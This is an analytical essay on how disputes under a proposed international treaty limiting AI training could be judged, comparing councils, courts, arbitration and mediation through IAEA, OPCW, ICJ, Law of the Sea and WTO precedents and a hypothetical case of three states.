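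In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium only once. Analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and the United States showed the agency's board satellite photographs of them. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. The Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

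The case against Iran took longer to reach a vote. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and by November 2003 the inspectors had documented years of undeclared nuclear work. The board delayed its finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran. It found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005 but didn't report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance again, mainly because Iran had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. It had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably didn't cause it, but Iran accused the agency of enabling the attack. An AI council that could recommend military action would face this accusation far more often.

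The table shows these votes along with two on Syria, one over a suspected secret reactor and one over chemical weapons:

| Case | For | Against | Abstained | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, nuclear, April 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | Against |
| Iran, nuclear, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained |
| Syria, nuclear, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | Against |
| Syria, chemical, July 2020 | 29 | 3 | 9 | Against |
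| Iran, nuclear, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |

If the United States and China had been the only voters and needed consensus, as in the November version, four of these five decisions would have failed. The 2005 finding might have passed, because a state that abstains doesn't necessarily block a consensus. More of the decisions would have passed under the September version, but it doesn't define a majority, and the 2011 finding against Syria would have depended on the definition. That finding had 17 votes on a 35-member board, one short of a majority of all members, and passed only because abstentions did not count. The 2025 finding against Iran would have passed under either definition, with one vote to spare if it had needed a majority of all 35 members.

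The chemical weapons case began with attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had carried them out. In July the council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and facilities. The decision needed 28 votes, two thirds of the council's 41 members, and would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained. Syria did not comply. In a second report, published on 12 April 2021, the investigators blamed Syria for another attack, on Saraqib in 2018. According to the disarmament blog The Trench, the Syrian government chose to continue major lies rather than admit to them.

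On 21 April 2021, the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office. According to the OPCW, the conference first seeks consensus, and if 24 hours of further effort fail, it can decide by two thirds of those present and voting. The suspension therefore needed 68 votes, and the 87 it received came from fewer than half of the members. It took effect four years after the attacks, and the Syrian government lost little beyond its voice in an organisation it had been deceiving.

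No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997, although the United States and others have repeatedly accused fellow members of keeping illegal chemical weapons programmes. An inspection that finds nothing can make a guilty state look innocent, and the accuser may have to reveal its intelligence or face a retaliatory request. These risks seem to have deterred governments even though a request is almost impossible to block. The draft AI treaty would also require a vote, yet it allows for 20 inspections a year in one country.

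States have used the Chemical Weapons Convention's clarification procedure, with poor results. In October 2021, 45 members asked Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied within the ten-day limit, largely with questions of its own. None of the 45 then requested a challenge inspection.

### Governments as judges

Critics can object that members of such a council would be judging their rivals, their allies and sometimes themselves. The IAEA's treatment of South Korea supports this objection. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA's board, on which South Korea then had a seat, expressed "serious concern" but made no finding of non-compliance. The quantities were far too small for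 a bomb and South Korea cooperated with the inspectors, so the leniency was defensible. Still, Iran could cite this leniency a year later, when the board found Iran in non-compliance.

The record suggests that governments are more likely to let a guilty state off than to condemn an innocent one. In all five cases in the table, the votes followed months or years of work by inspectors, and it is hard to name a state that the IAEA board found in non-compliance without a serious technical case against it. But boards have delayed findings for diplomatic reasons, and China and Russia have often voted to protect states they had good relations with. Western governments also have friendly states to protect. B therefore has less reason to fear that a hostile council will condemn it wrongly than A has to fear that B's friends on the council will protect B from a justified finding.

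Scher and colleagues argue for the council because they hope it would rule quickly enough for members to wait before taking Protective Actions, and because they want experts in cutting-edge AI to carry out the inspections. They concede that no agreement can restrain a state that believes its security requires it to act. The September notes also acknowledge that governments might not trust the agency to stay independent of its most powerful members, a problem the November version addresses by putting the two most powerful members in charge.

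A small council can meet quickly. The OPCW's rules of procedure normally call for only 72 hours' notice of a meeting, and less where the convention requires it. But in Iran's case, the board was not willing to vote on a finding until almost two years after inspectors had most of their evidence. Neither the time needed to call a meeting nor a lack of expertise caused that delay. Speed and expertise justify having a capable technical staff, but not letting governments decide whether the staff's evidence proves a violation.

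A better arrangement would let the technical staff publish its factual findings without a vote and leave the consequences to the council. The OPCW's investigators worked this way when they attributed the Syrian attacks before the council voted. The September version of the AI draft includes a limited form of this arrangement. If the agency determines that a declared training run violates the treaty, it must give every member enough information to judge for itself. The November version removes this duty, shares information about declared runs with the United States and China, and lets either country veto the technical staff's decisions.

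If the September duty also covered undeclared runs, the staff could publish purchase records showing that B's company had bought 2,000 chips and never declared them. B could still dispute what the records meant, and its allies could still vote against a finding, but the other members would have evidence from neither A nor B.

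## Courts, arbitration and mediation

An AI treaty could send disputes to people who answer to neither government involved, instead of to a council of governments. These could be the judges of a standing court, arbitrators appointed for one case, or a mediator who helps the two governments reach a deal. The MIRI draft does not provide for any of them. Most already exist, and a treaty could name one in a single sentence, but getting the disputing states to consent would be difficult.

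### Where a dispute could go

The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, is the UN's main court. Only states can bring or defend cases there, and its judgments bind them. Every UN member has access to the court. A state can accept its jurisdiction by consenting to a single case, by joining a treaty that names the court, or by making a general declaration, which covers disputes with any other state that has made one. About 75 of the UN's 193 members have made such a declaration.

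Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made one, and the government in Beijing disowned an earlier Chinese declaration in 1972. France, the United States and Britain all accepted the court's jurisdiction in general terms, then withdrew or narrowed their acceptance after weaker states sued them over weapons or the use of force. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States withdrew its own after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Britain narrowly won a case brought by the Marshall Islands over nuclear disarmament, then excluded disputes about nuclear weapons from its declaration unless the other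 four recognised nuclear powers also took part.

Arbitration gives the disputing states more control. Despite its name, the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), founded in 1899, is an office in The Hague that provides staff, rules and hearing rooms for tribunals formed case by case. States, international organisations and companies can all use it. A and B could therefore keep the hearings private, choose arbitrators who understand computing, and include the company that runs the cluster if it agreed. The award would bind everyone who had consented. Even hostile states sometimes accept arbitration. The United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in 1981, after the hostage crisis, and it has disposed of nearly 4,000 cases. But those cases were mostly about money, and Iran had frozen assets to recover.

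A treaty could also create its own AI tribunal, as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea did with a tribunal in Hamburg. The drafters could decide who may appear and whether rulings bind, and the judges would gradually become familiar with the technology. However, the tribunal might receive few cases. The one in Hamburg has received only about 30 in 30 years.

| Forum | Who can use it | Does the result bind? | United States | China |
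|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | States | Yes | Ended its general acceptance in 1986, though some older treaties still bind it | No general acceptance |
| Arbitration through the PCA | States, organisations and companies that agree | Yes | Belongs to the PCA but chooses what to arbitrate | Same, and boycotted the South China Sea arbitration |
| New AI tribunal | Whoever the treaty admits | If the treaty says so | No known position | No known position |
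| International Organization for Mediation | States, and companies in commercial or investment disputes | Only a settlement that both sides sign | Did not sign at the founding ceremony | Founder and host |

### Mediation in Hong Kong

The International Organization for Mediation is the newest of these forums and the one China has promoted most actively. Thirty-three states, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, signed its founding convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025, and it entered into force that August. Its mediators cannot impose a solution. Under the convention, which Serbia's ratification law reproduces in English, both states must agree to start mediation, and either can normally stop it at any time. A state can declare in advance that whole categories of dispute are unsuitable for mediation, but it can still agree to mediate a particular dispute in one of those categories.

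These mediation terms are attractive to a government that has broken a treaty, because the proceedings are confidential and neither side can later quote the other's admissions or settlement offers in court. A signed settlement binds both states, but neither admits anything about the facts or the law by signing it. For example, State B could promise to dismantle the cluster in State C without conceding that it had built it.

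If Finke is right that damage to reputation is the main deterrent to cheating, a secret settlement without an admission removes most of the punishment. Other members that had suspected B would learn little unless A and B agreed to publish the settlement.

Article 26 is also an obstacle in the invented case. If a dispute between two states involves a third, the organisation cannot mediate, and its Secretary-General must refuse to register the request, unless the third state consents beforehand. The convention does not define how closely a state must be involved. A data centre on C's territory would probably be enough, in which case C could block mediation between A and B by doing nothing. A and B could avoid the problem by hiring a mediator privately or by limiting the talks to what B's company does at its headquarters.

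Mediation can run alongside a court case if both sides agree, so a treaty can provide for both. By itself, though, mediation adds a skilled go-between to the negotiations described earlier, and B can still walk out.

### What AI proposals say about judges

Few AI proposals specify a forum for settling disputes. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, none of which is a court. The models include scientific panels, joint laboratories and bodies that enforce restrictions. The three draft treaties that Scholefield and colleagues compare would establish an agency, a commission and an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research.

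*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, makes the clearest call for adjudication. It proposes a broad convention with a separate protocol on AI safety. The protocol would have five institutions, including an "Adjudicator" that could be new or adapted from an existing body. The Adjudicator would decide disputes between members and cases from places whose own law was inadequate, for instance because it had no rules on liability for AI.

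The Adjudicator would then report its findings to a political council and recommend remedies or penalties. The council would decide on enforcement and adopt some of the rules the Adjudicator applied. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say whether the council could reject a finding, who would appoint the adjudicators, or whether a member could refuse to appear. They describe their recommendations as preliminary, so these gaps are understandable, but A and B would disagree most about these points. If the council could overrule the Adjudicator, B could still escape an adverse finding by securing enough friendly votes.

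Other proposals point to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members can bring complaints against one another without fresh consent for each case. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) praises the WTO's binding procedure as a model for "transparent, impartial, and enforceable" dispute resolution in AI. The conference is based in Beijing and mainly Chinese experts wrote the report, but the report does not commit the Chinese government. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* also takes the WTO as one of four models, because its rulings carry economic weight. Her organisation, however, would enforce its rules by cutting off violators' licensed access to powerful models. Stakeholders could appeal, but she does not say who would hear the appeals. Cutting off access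 would do little against B, which is training its own model.

*Treaty-Following AI* gives an adjudicator a more developed role. It proposes that states deploy AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. The agents would have to interpret the treaty every time they acted, and two states' agents might reach different conclusions. One solution it offers is a special court or arbitral body whose rulings the agents would follow. This body could decide real disputes and also rule on hypothetical ones, so that the agents had precedents before a problem arose.

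Advance rulings would be useful even without such agents. A tribunal could decide in the treaty's first year whether serving customers with a finished model counts as training, before B had any chips in C to defend. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that judges may drift from what the members intended, which could drive states to withdraw. It cites the fight over the WTO's Appellate Body as an example. It leaves open what jurisdiction the tribunal would have over an unwilling state.

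*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty under international law to take precautions against catastrophic AI, but concedes that it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction to rule on that duty. It therefore suggests taking complaints to human rights courts, as campaigners have done over climate change. Such complaints could be brought against European governments, but they could not produce a binding judgment against the United States or China, since neither has accepted the jurisdiction of an international human rights court.

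### Three ways to write the clause

The strongest clause gives every member a right to sue. Article IX of the Genocide Convention of 1948 lets any party to a dispute about the convention take it to the International Court of Justice. The Gambia used the clause to sue Myanmar in 2019, and the court accepted that a state could bring such a case without having suffered any special harm. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a small member sue B even if the data centre posed no particular threat to that member.

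A could file its claim without asking B. The court could decide whether B had broken its own promises, but it could not rule on whether C had acted unlawfully. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the court refused to decide a claim that depended on the responsibility of an absent state. A would therefore need to base its case on what B ordered, paid for or failed to prevent.

The Genocide Convention also shows how governments can opt out of such clauses. The United States and China both joined with reservations rejecting Article IX, and in 1999 the court dismissed a genocide claim by Yugoslavia against the United States for that reason. An AI treaty with compulsory jurisdiction would have to prohibit such reservations, and either country might then refuse to join.

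A weaker clause subjects members to adjudication only if they opt in. Article 22 of a Saudi proposal for the UN plastics treaty, for example, lets a member declare that it accepts arbitration, the International Court of Justice or both. The declaration applies only towards members that have accepted the same procedure. A member can revoke it on three months' notice, although cases already under way continue. If two members have no procedure in common and have not settled their dispute within twelve months, either can demand conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and recommends a solution.

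If B planned to cheat, it would make no declaration. A could force it into conciliation after a year, but by then the cluster could have done about 26 times the computing needed to pass the limit, and B could ignore the commission's report. Few states have opted in under clauses like this. Only a handful of the nearly 200 members of the 1992 UN climate convention have accepted court or arbitration under its very similar clause. An opt-in clause could still be worth having between countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which might trust a court more than a council run by two superpowers.

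Members of the Law of the Sea Convention accept binding procedures for most disputes when they join, but Article 298 lets them exclude certain categories, including military activities. Most of the roughly 170 members have not used the exclusion, which suggests that governments that would never have volunteered for a court will often accept one when it is the default. But among the major military powers, Britain, China, France and Russia have all excluded military activities, and the United States has not joined. When US senators considered membership in 2007, their draft terms would have let the United States alone decide which of its activities were military.

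If the AI treaty had such a clause, B's obvious response would be to call the data centre military. A large training run can serve an army as well as a business, so the exclusion could cover most of the treaty. But B, having blamed a private company, would then have to admit that the cluster was part of its defence programme. The South China Sea tribunal held China to a similar choice, treating its island-building as civilian because China had publicly described it that way.

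Much would depend on who decided what was military. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, judges have decided this. After Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels in 2018, an arbitral tribunal ruled that the confrontation at sea was a military activity but that Russia's later treatment of the ships and crews was not. Russia therefore could not exclude the whole dispute just by calling it military. If an AI treaty instead let each state decide for itself, as the American senators wanted, the opt-out would give B a veto. A sensible compromise would be to exclude only facilities that a member had declared as military in advance, which would leave an undeclared cluster in C within the court's jurisdiction.

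### Evidence that nobody wants to show

If A gets B before a tribunal, A has to prove its case, and its best evidence may be an intercepted message or a source inside the company. Showing this evidence to the judges usually means showing it to B. When the United States withdrew from the Nicaragua case in January 1985, it said that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present to a court that included judges from two Warsaw Pact countries. The court continued without the United States and ruled against it in 1986.

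An accuser that withholds its strongest evidence may fail to prove its case. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States had to show that Iran had fired the missile that hit a tanker near Kuwait in 1987. It relied partly on satellite images of suspected launch sites, and in 2003 the court found the evidence insufficient.

International judges have been cautious when the accused state withholds evidence. In its genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia wanted full copies of defence council minutes that Serbia had partly blacked out on security grounds. The International Court of Justice declined to order Serbia to produce them, and in 2007 it found that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia itself had committed genocide. The decision drew strong criticism, including from the court's vice-president.

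The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 is more encouraging for A. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania denied knowing about them. Because Albania controlled the area, Britain could not easily obtain direct proof, so the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Naval experts appointed by the court went to the coast and reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed the minelaying. The court concluded that Albania must have known. (Britain had refused to hand over some naval orders, and the court did not hold this against it.)

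A could use the same reasoning about records at the company's headquarters, which B controls. It would help less with the building itself, since C controls the territory. An AI treaty could go further and require the tribunal to assume that any chip records or computer logs a member refuses to produce would hurt that member's case. WTO judges can already draw such conclusions. The rule would put pressure on B without requiring A to reveal its sources, although A would still need some evidence that the records existed.

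Trade secrets are easier to protect. In the WTO disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, only approved people could see the most sensitive commercial information, under strict controls on where and how they read it. The PCA's 2011 rules for disputes about outer space go further. They let a tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser, who examines secret material and answers the tribunal's questions about it without showing it to the other side, or even to the arbitrators. An adviser could check the company's purchase records and report only how many chips it had bought. This would work well for customer lists and chip designs, but less well for intelligence, because A would have to trust the adviser with its sources and B would have to accept an answer it could not test.

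Some of the evidence would be available to both sides but hard to interpret. Suppose electricity records show that the 2,000 chips ran for 20 days. If they achieved 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and broke the limit. At 25%, they performed about 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stayed within it. Only the computer logs would show which figure was right, and B's side could have altered them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the most advanced state actors will be trying to defeat any verification system, and a tribunal should probably make the same assumption when it weighs the logs.

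Judges have not always handled technical disputes well. When Argentina sued Uruguay over pollution from a pulp mill, both governments put scientists on their legal teams, where nobody could cross-examine them. The International Court of Justice criticised this practice in its 2010 judgment but resolved the scientific questions itself, and two judges objected that it should have appointed its own experts. The court did better in 2014, when it ruled on Australia's challenge to Japan's claim that its Antarctic whaling was scientific research. Lawyers cross-examined the experts, and Japan's own witness conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their sample sizes clearly. The court asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, rather than trying to define science, and found that it was not.

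That approach would suit B's claim that the chips only serve customers. A tribunal might never establish what ran on them, but it could ask whether anyone would build a service for customers that way. If the chips shared the kind of fast network that large training runs need, and hardly any data left the building, B would have to explain why a service for customers looked like that.

### Would the great powers agree?

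Independent adjudication matters most to the members with the least influence elsewhere. The Netherlands, which would have no vote on violations under the November version of the MIRI draft, could at least bring a claim to a court and receive a reasoned decision. Judges have national loyalties, but they must explain their decisions in public, and they sometimes rule against powerful states. Nicaragua won a case against the United States, and so did Antigua and Barbuda, a country of under 100,000 people, in a WTO dispute over online gambling.

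A court's ruling would also carry more weight outside the treaty. C and other non-members might dismiss a council's finding as the opinion of B's rivals, but they would find it harder to dismiss the ruling of a court that had heard B's defence. B might also want a court if A had cut off B's chip supply over an accusation that turned out to be wrong.

The United States and China, whose membership matters most, have accepted compulsory jurisdiction over each other at the WTO and have brought dozens of complaints there, but their attitudes change when a dispute involves security. In December 2022 China filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to review national security. The same month, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium, and it refused to accept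 the rulings. China similarly objects to outside review of territorial disputes. An AI treaty would concern the same chips, and both governments would certainly call it a security matter.

Arms control treaties reflect this attitude. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute clause, and none of the other arms control treaties described earlier lets one member take another to court without the other's consent. A drafter who insisted on compulsory jurisdiction over secret training runs would be asking for more than any of these treaties contains, from governments that are less willing to agree to it. Losing the United States or China over this clause would be a mistake, because a court could do little about frontier AI without jurisdiction over both countries.

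A treaty can grant a limited right to sue. The standard safeguards agreement between the IAEA and states without nuclear weapons lets either side demand binding arbitration about what the agreement means or how it applies, except over a finding by the agency's board that it cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. Governments have accepted compulsory arbitration within a security regime, on condition that the most contentious question stays with a political body.

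An AI treaty could divide its disputes in a similar way. Arbitrators could decide what counts as training, whether a member is responsible for what its companies do abroad, and whether an inspector may see a certain record. The council, or preferably the technical staff, would decide what had happened in a data centre. The arbitrators' questions would not require A to reveal its intelligence, and small members could raise them as easily as large ones. The United States and China might still refuse, since a ruling on the meaning of "training" could cost their companies a great deal. But if they agreed, A could obtain a binding decision that B was responsible for anything its company did in C, even if B still denied that the company had done anything.

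## Who appoints the judges and arbitrators

A right to arbitration is of little use if the other state can keep the tribunal from forming. Suppose the AI treaty lets states A and B name one arbitrator each and agree on a third. B consented to arbitration when it joined, but if it never names an arbitrator and nobody else can fill its seat, there is no tribunal to hear A's case.

Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania blocked cases this way after the Second World War. Their 1947 peace treaties sent disputes to three-member commissions. Each side was to name one member, and the UN Secretary-General could name the third if they could not agree. When Britain and the United States accused the three governments of violating human rights, all three refused to name a member. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that they were obliged to name one. It also advised that the treaties did not let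 the Secretary-General appoint the third member while a government's own seat was empty, and the commissions never met.

### How seats get filled

Most arbitration between states begins with each side naming one member and the two sides agreeing on the rest. Arbitrators must be independent of the state that names them, but governments like having at least one person on the tribunal whose judgement they trust. This method works well when both sides want a decision. When either does not, the treaty needs an appointing authority, a person or body that fills any seat still empty after a deadline. The authority must be able to fill the absent state's own seat, a power the 1947 treaties left out.

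A standing court has its judges before any dispute begins. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the 15 judges of the International Court of Justice for nine-year terms, and the veto does not apply. A state with no judge of its own nationality on the court can add one for its case, but the case proceeds even if it doesn't. Governments trade votes in these elections, but a state that has been sued cannot reopen them.

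Treaties often include a roster of people whom states have nominated in advance. A roster speeds up selection, but someone still needs the power to choose from it.

### Annex VII of the Law of the Sea Convention

Annex VII of the Law of the Sea Convention has the best-tested combination of these rules. It provides arbitration for states that have not chosen the same court. Petrig (2026), in *Law of the Sea Arbitration*, counts 15 tribunals formed under it by mid-2025. Each tribunal has five members unless the disputing states agree otherwise, according to the text reproduced by the Philippine maritime institute IMOA. The appointing authority is the President of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg.

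The table compares the annex's deadlines with what happened after the Philippines brought its South China Sea case against China. Most of the dates come from ITLOS's *Arbitrators Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings* (2013).

| Step | Deadline | South China Sea case |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant files its claim and names one arbitrator | Day 0 | 22 January 2013: Rüdiger Wolfrum (Germany) |
| The other state names one | Day 30 | China named nobody |
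| The claimant can ask the President to fill that seat | Two more weeks | Request on 22 February; Stanislaw Pawlak (Poland) appointed in March |
| Both states agree on the other three and on who presides | Day 60 | No agreement |
| Either state can ask the President to appoint them | Two more weeks | Request on 25 March |
| The President appoints | 30 days from the request | 24 April: Jean-Pierre Cot (France), Chris Pinto (Sri Lanka), Alfred Soons (Netherlands) |

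If every step takes as long as the annex allows, the tribunal is complete after 104 days. The Philippines had one in 92.

The annex also limits whom the President can choose. The President must consult both states and choose from a list of nominees, four from each member of the convention at most, although Petrig notes that presidents have sometimes appointed people who weren't on it. The appointees must all have different nationalities, and none may work for, live in or be a national of a disputing state. If the President is a national of a disputing state, the next most senior eligible judge makes the appointments.

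B also could not stop such a tribunal by staying away later. The arbitrators decide by majority, and they can do so as long as fewer than half of them are absent. But before ruling against an absent state, they must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

States usually fail to agree on all of a tribunal's members. According to Petrig, the ITLOS President has appointed members of nine of the 15 tribunals, and the Vice-President has done so for a tenth. A treaty that relied on agreement alone would therefore leave most of its tribunals incomplete.

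### What the appointments achieved in the South China Sea

Pinto, whom the President had chosen to preside, stepped down in May 2013 because his wife is Filipino, according to the Inquirer's *Panel to hear PH case vs China now complete*. ITLOS's *New Arbitrator and President Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings* (2013) reports that Thomas Mensah of Ghana replaced him on 21 June. The final tribunal had four Europeans and one African. In *Game On! ITLOS President Appoints Final 3 Members of Philippines-China Tribunal* (2013), a contributor to the international law blog Opinio Juris had already expressed surprise that nobody on the tribunal came from East or Southeast Asia.

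Chinese officials later attacked the President himself, Shunji Yanai. He was Japanese, Japan has its own island dispute with China, and he had advised the Japanese government on defence. Annex VII disqualified only nationals of the disputing states, so he was eligible. China had grounds to complain about how this looked, but by staying away it gave up the chance to name one of the five arbitrators and bargain over three others.

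On 12 July 2016 the tribunal issued a unanimous award (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *The South China Sea Arbitration*, 2016). It held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond the zones that the convention gives every coastal state. It also found that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. It did not decide who owns the islands, because the convention does not cover that.

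China has never complied with the 2016 South China Sea ruling. In July 2026, its embassy in Manila called the ruling "illegal, null and void", AP's *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing* (2026) reports. Fourteen countries, including the United States and Japan, marked the ruling's tenth anniversary by declaring it final and binding. Eight days later, Chinese coast guards with wooden sticks attacked Philippine sailors in an inflatable boat, according to ANI's *On tenth anniversary, China sprays invective over South China Sea ruling*.

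The appointing authority ensured that the Philippines got a decision, and other governments still cite it ten years later. But appointment rules cannot make a powerful state obey. Under an AI treaty, a decision that B ignored could still damage its reputation, especially if B could not plausibly say that a rival had picked the judges.

### How a state can fight over the seats

A state that takes part in a case can cause more trouble over appointments than one that stays away. In Ukraine's case over the three naval vessels that Russia seized in 2018, both governments named an arbitrator on time and the ITLOS President appointed the other three. In November 2023 Russia challenged two of those three, Wolfrum and Donald McRae. Both had voted for a declaration by the Institute of International Law, a scholarly body, on aggression in Ukraine. In March 2024 the three unchallenged arbitrators upheld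 the challenges by two votes to one, with Russia's appointee in the majority.

Russia then argued that Annex VII had no procedure for filling a seat emptied by a successful challenge, and asked the tribunal to create one. The tribunal postponed a hearing planned for May. The ITLOS President appointed replacements in August, and another in October after one of them resigned over a conflict of interest. Russia objected that he had not consulted it properly. He had invited both governments to Hamburg, but Russia cited visa and travel problems, so he consulted them by letter.

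In its *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025), the tribunal said that it could check whether the President had made a manifest error or ignored a mandatory rule, but could not replace his choices with its own. It rejected Russia's objections, over the dissent of Vylegzhanin, the Russian appointee. The decision came almost 17 months after the two arbitrators left.

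A few more words in Annex VII could have prevented much of this delay. The annex says that "any vacancy" should be filled in the same way as the original seat, but Russia still disputed how this rule applied. An AI treaty should say that the rule applies however the vacancy arose, including through a successful challenge, and that letters count as consultation.

### The World Trade Organization's empty court

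The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against the rulings of trade panels, should have seven members serving four-year terms, and three must sit on each appeal. WTO members appoint all seven by consensus, so a single government can block every appointment, and no other authority can fill the seats.

The United States began blocking appointments to the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2016, when it refused a South Korean member a second term, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. It complained that the body exceeded its deadlines, treated its own rulings as precedents and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal, and the last member left a year later. Panels still issue rulings, but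 a losing state can appeal to the empty body, which stops the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this in January 2023 with the rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. By 2025, 130 of the 166 WTO members supported a proposal to start filling the seats, but the United States kept blocking it.

Requiring consensus to appoint judges is therefore more dangerous than letting a party refuse one arbitrator in one case, because it lets a single member shut down the court for everyone. An AI tribunal would face the same risk if the council in the November version of the MIRI draft appointed its judges. The United States or China could block new appointments and wait for the sitting judges' terms to expire.

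### The interim appeal arrangement

Some WTO members responded by creating a substitute among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which began in 2020. It uses an existing WTO rule that lets disputing members agree to arbitration. Participants promise one another not to appeal to the empty Appellate Body. Instead, three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. They are chosen by rotation, so the disputing governments cannot pick their own.

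Each participant could nominate one candidate for the pool, senior WTO figures screened the nominees, and the participants approved its ten members by consensus. The same rule disabled the Appellate Body, but here only governments that wanted a court had to agree.

After Britain, Malaysia and Paraguay joined in 2025, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the European Union and each of its 27 states. China, Japan and, through the EU, the Netherlands belonged, but the United States, South Korea and Taiwan did not. By mid-2025, after five years, it had produced only two awards. The first, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. In the second, in July 2025, the arbitrators largely sided with the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad. But several other disputes between participants ended without an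 appeal, and the arrangement may have helped by removing the option of filing an appeal that nobody could hear.

The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) is an encouraging precedent for an AI treaty with incomplete membership. It shows that willing members can create a working tribunal without waiting for the most reluctant one. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, could create one even if the United States and China refused to join. But the tribunal could hear a dispute between two states only if both had joined.

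### Electing a bench without a veto

Governments negotiating at the UN over how to settle investment disputes are trying to avoid what happened to the Appellate Body. *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement (ISDS)* (2025), from the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, contains a draft statute for a standing tribunal and an appeals tribunal that would hear claims between foreign investors and states.

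Each member state could nominate up to four candidates from any country, including non-members. The member states could also invite nominations from outside organisations. A screening committee, provisionally of seven people, would check the candidates' qualifications and publish a list of those it found suitable. People on the committee could not take instructions from governments, and could not join the tribunals until some years after leaving the committee. The member states would then elect the judges by secret ballot for nine-year terms. Each region would have seats, and no two judges on the same tribunal could come from the same country.

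To win, a candidate would need two thirds of the votes cast, including the votes of a majority of all members, and voting would continue until every regional seat was full. No single government could block an election. The statute is still a draft, and many details, including the size of the committee, remain in brackets.

The model would suit an AI treaty with many members better than one with few. If the treaty began with only the United States and China, a two-thirds majority would require both votes, so either country could again veto appointments. The draft's qualifications would also need to change, because they require experience in international law and disputes but not in any technical subject.

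### What the AI drafts say

The AI drafts have almost nothing on appointing a tribunal, mostly because they do not create one. The nearest equivalent is the MIRI draft's rule that the requesting and inspected states must both approve the inspectors. B could block an inspection team by withholding its approval, much as Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania blocked their commissions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A member can reject individual inspectors when the organisation circulates its list of names, but once notified of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone on the list from the team. An AI treaty could copy this rule for inspectors, and the same principle is useful for arbitrators. States should be able to object to them before anyone knows which case they will hear.

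### A rule for A, B and C

For A's case against B, a five-member tribunal modeled on Annex VII would be a sensible start. A would name one arbitrator in its claim, and B would name another by a fixed date. The appointing authority would choose the other three from a roster of people whom the members had nominated and an independent committee had screened. It would send A and B the same list of names, and each could strike out a few and rank the rest, as parties do in much commercial arbitration. If B did not respond, the authority would choose the three anyway and also appoint B's arbitrator.

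The appointing authority should be an office outside the treaty, because A or B may sit on the executive council and the Director-General's staff may be witnesses. The UN Secretary-General is a possibility, but the United States and China can each veto a second term for him, which would worry a small state in a case against either. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration is probably the best choice. The United States and China both belong to that organisation, and its head already performs this task for other tribunals. The treaty should name a substitute in case the Secretary-General is a national of A, B or C. C is included because its interests are close to the case, although it is not a disputing state.

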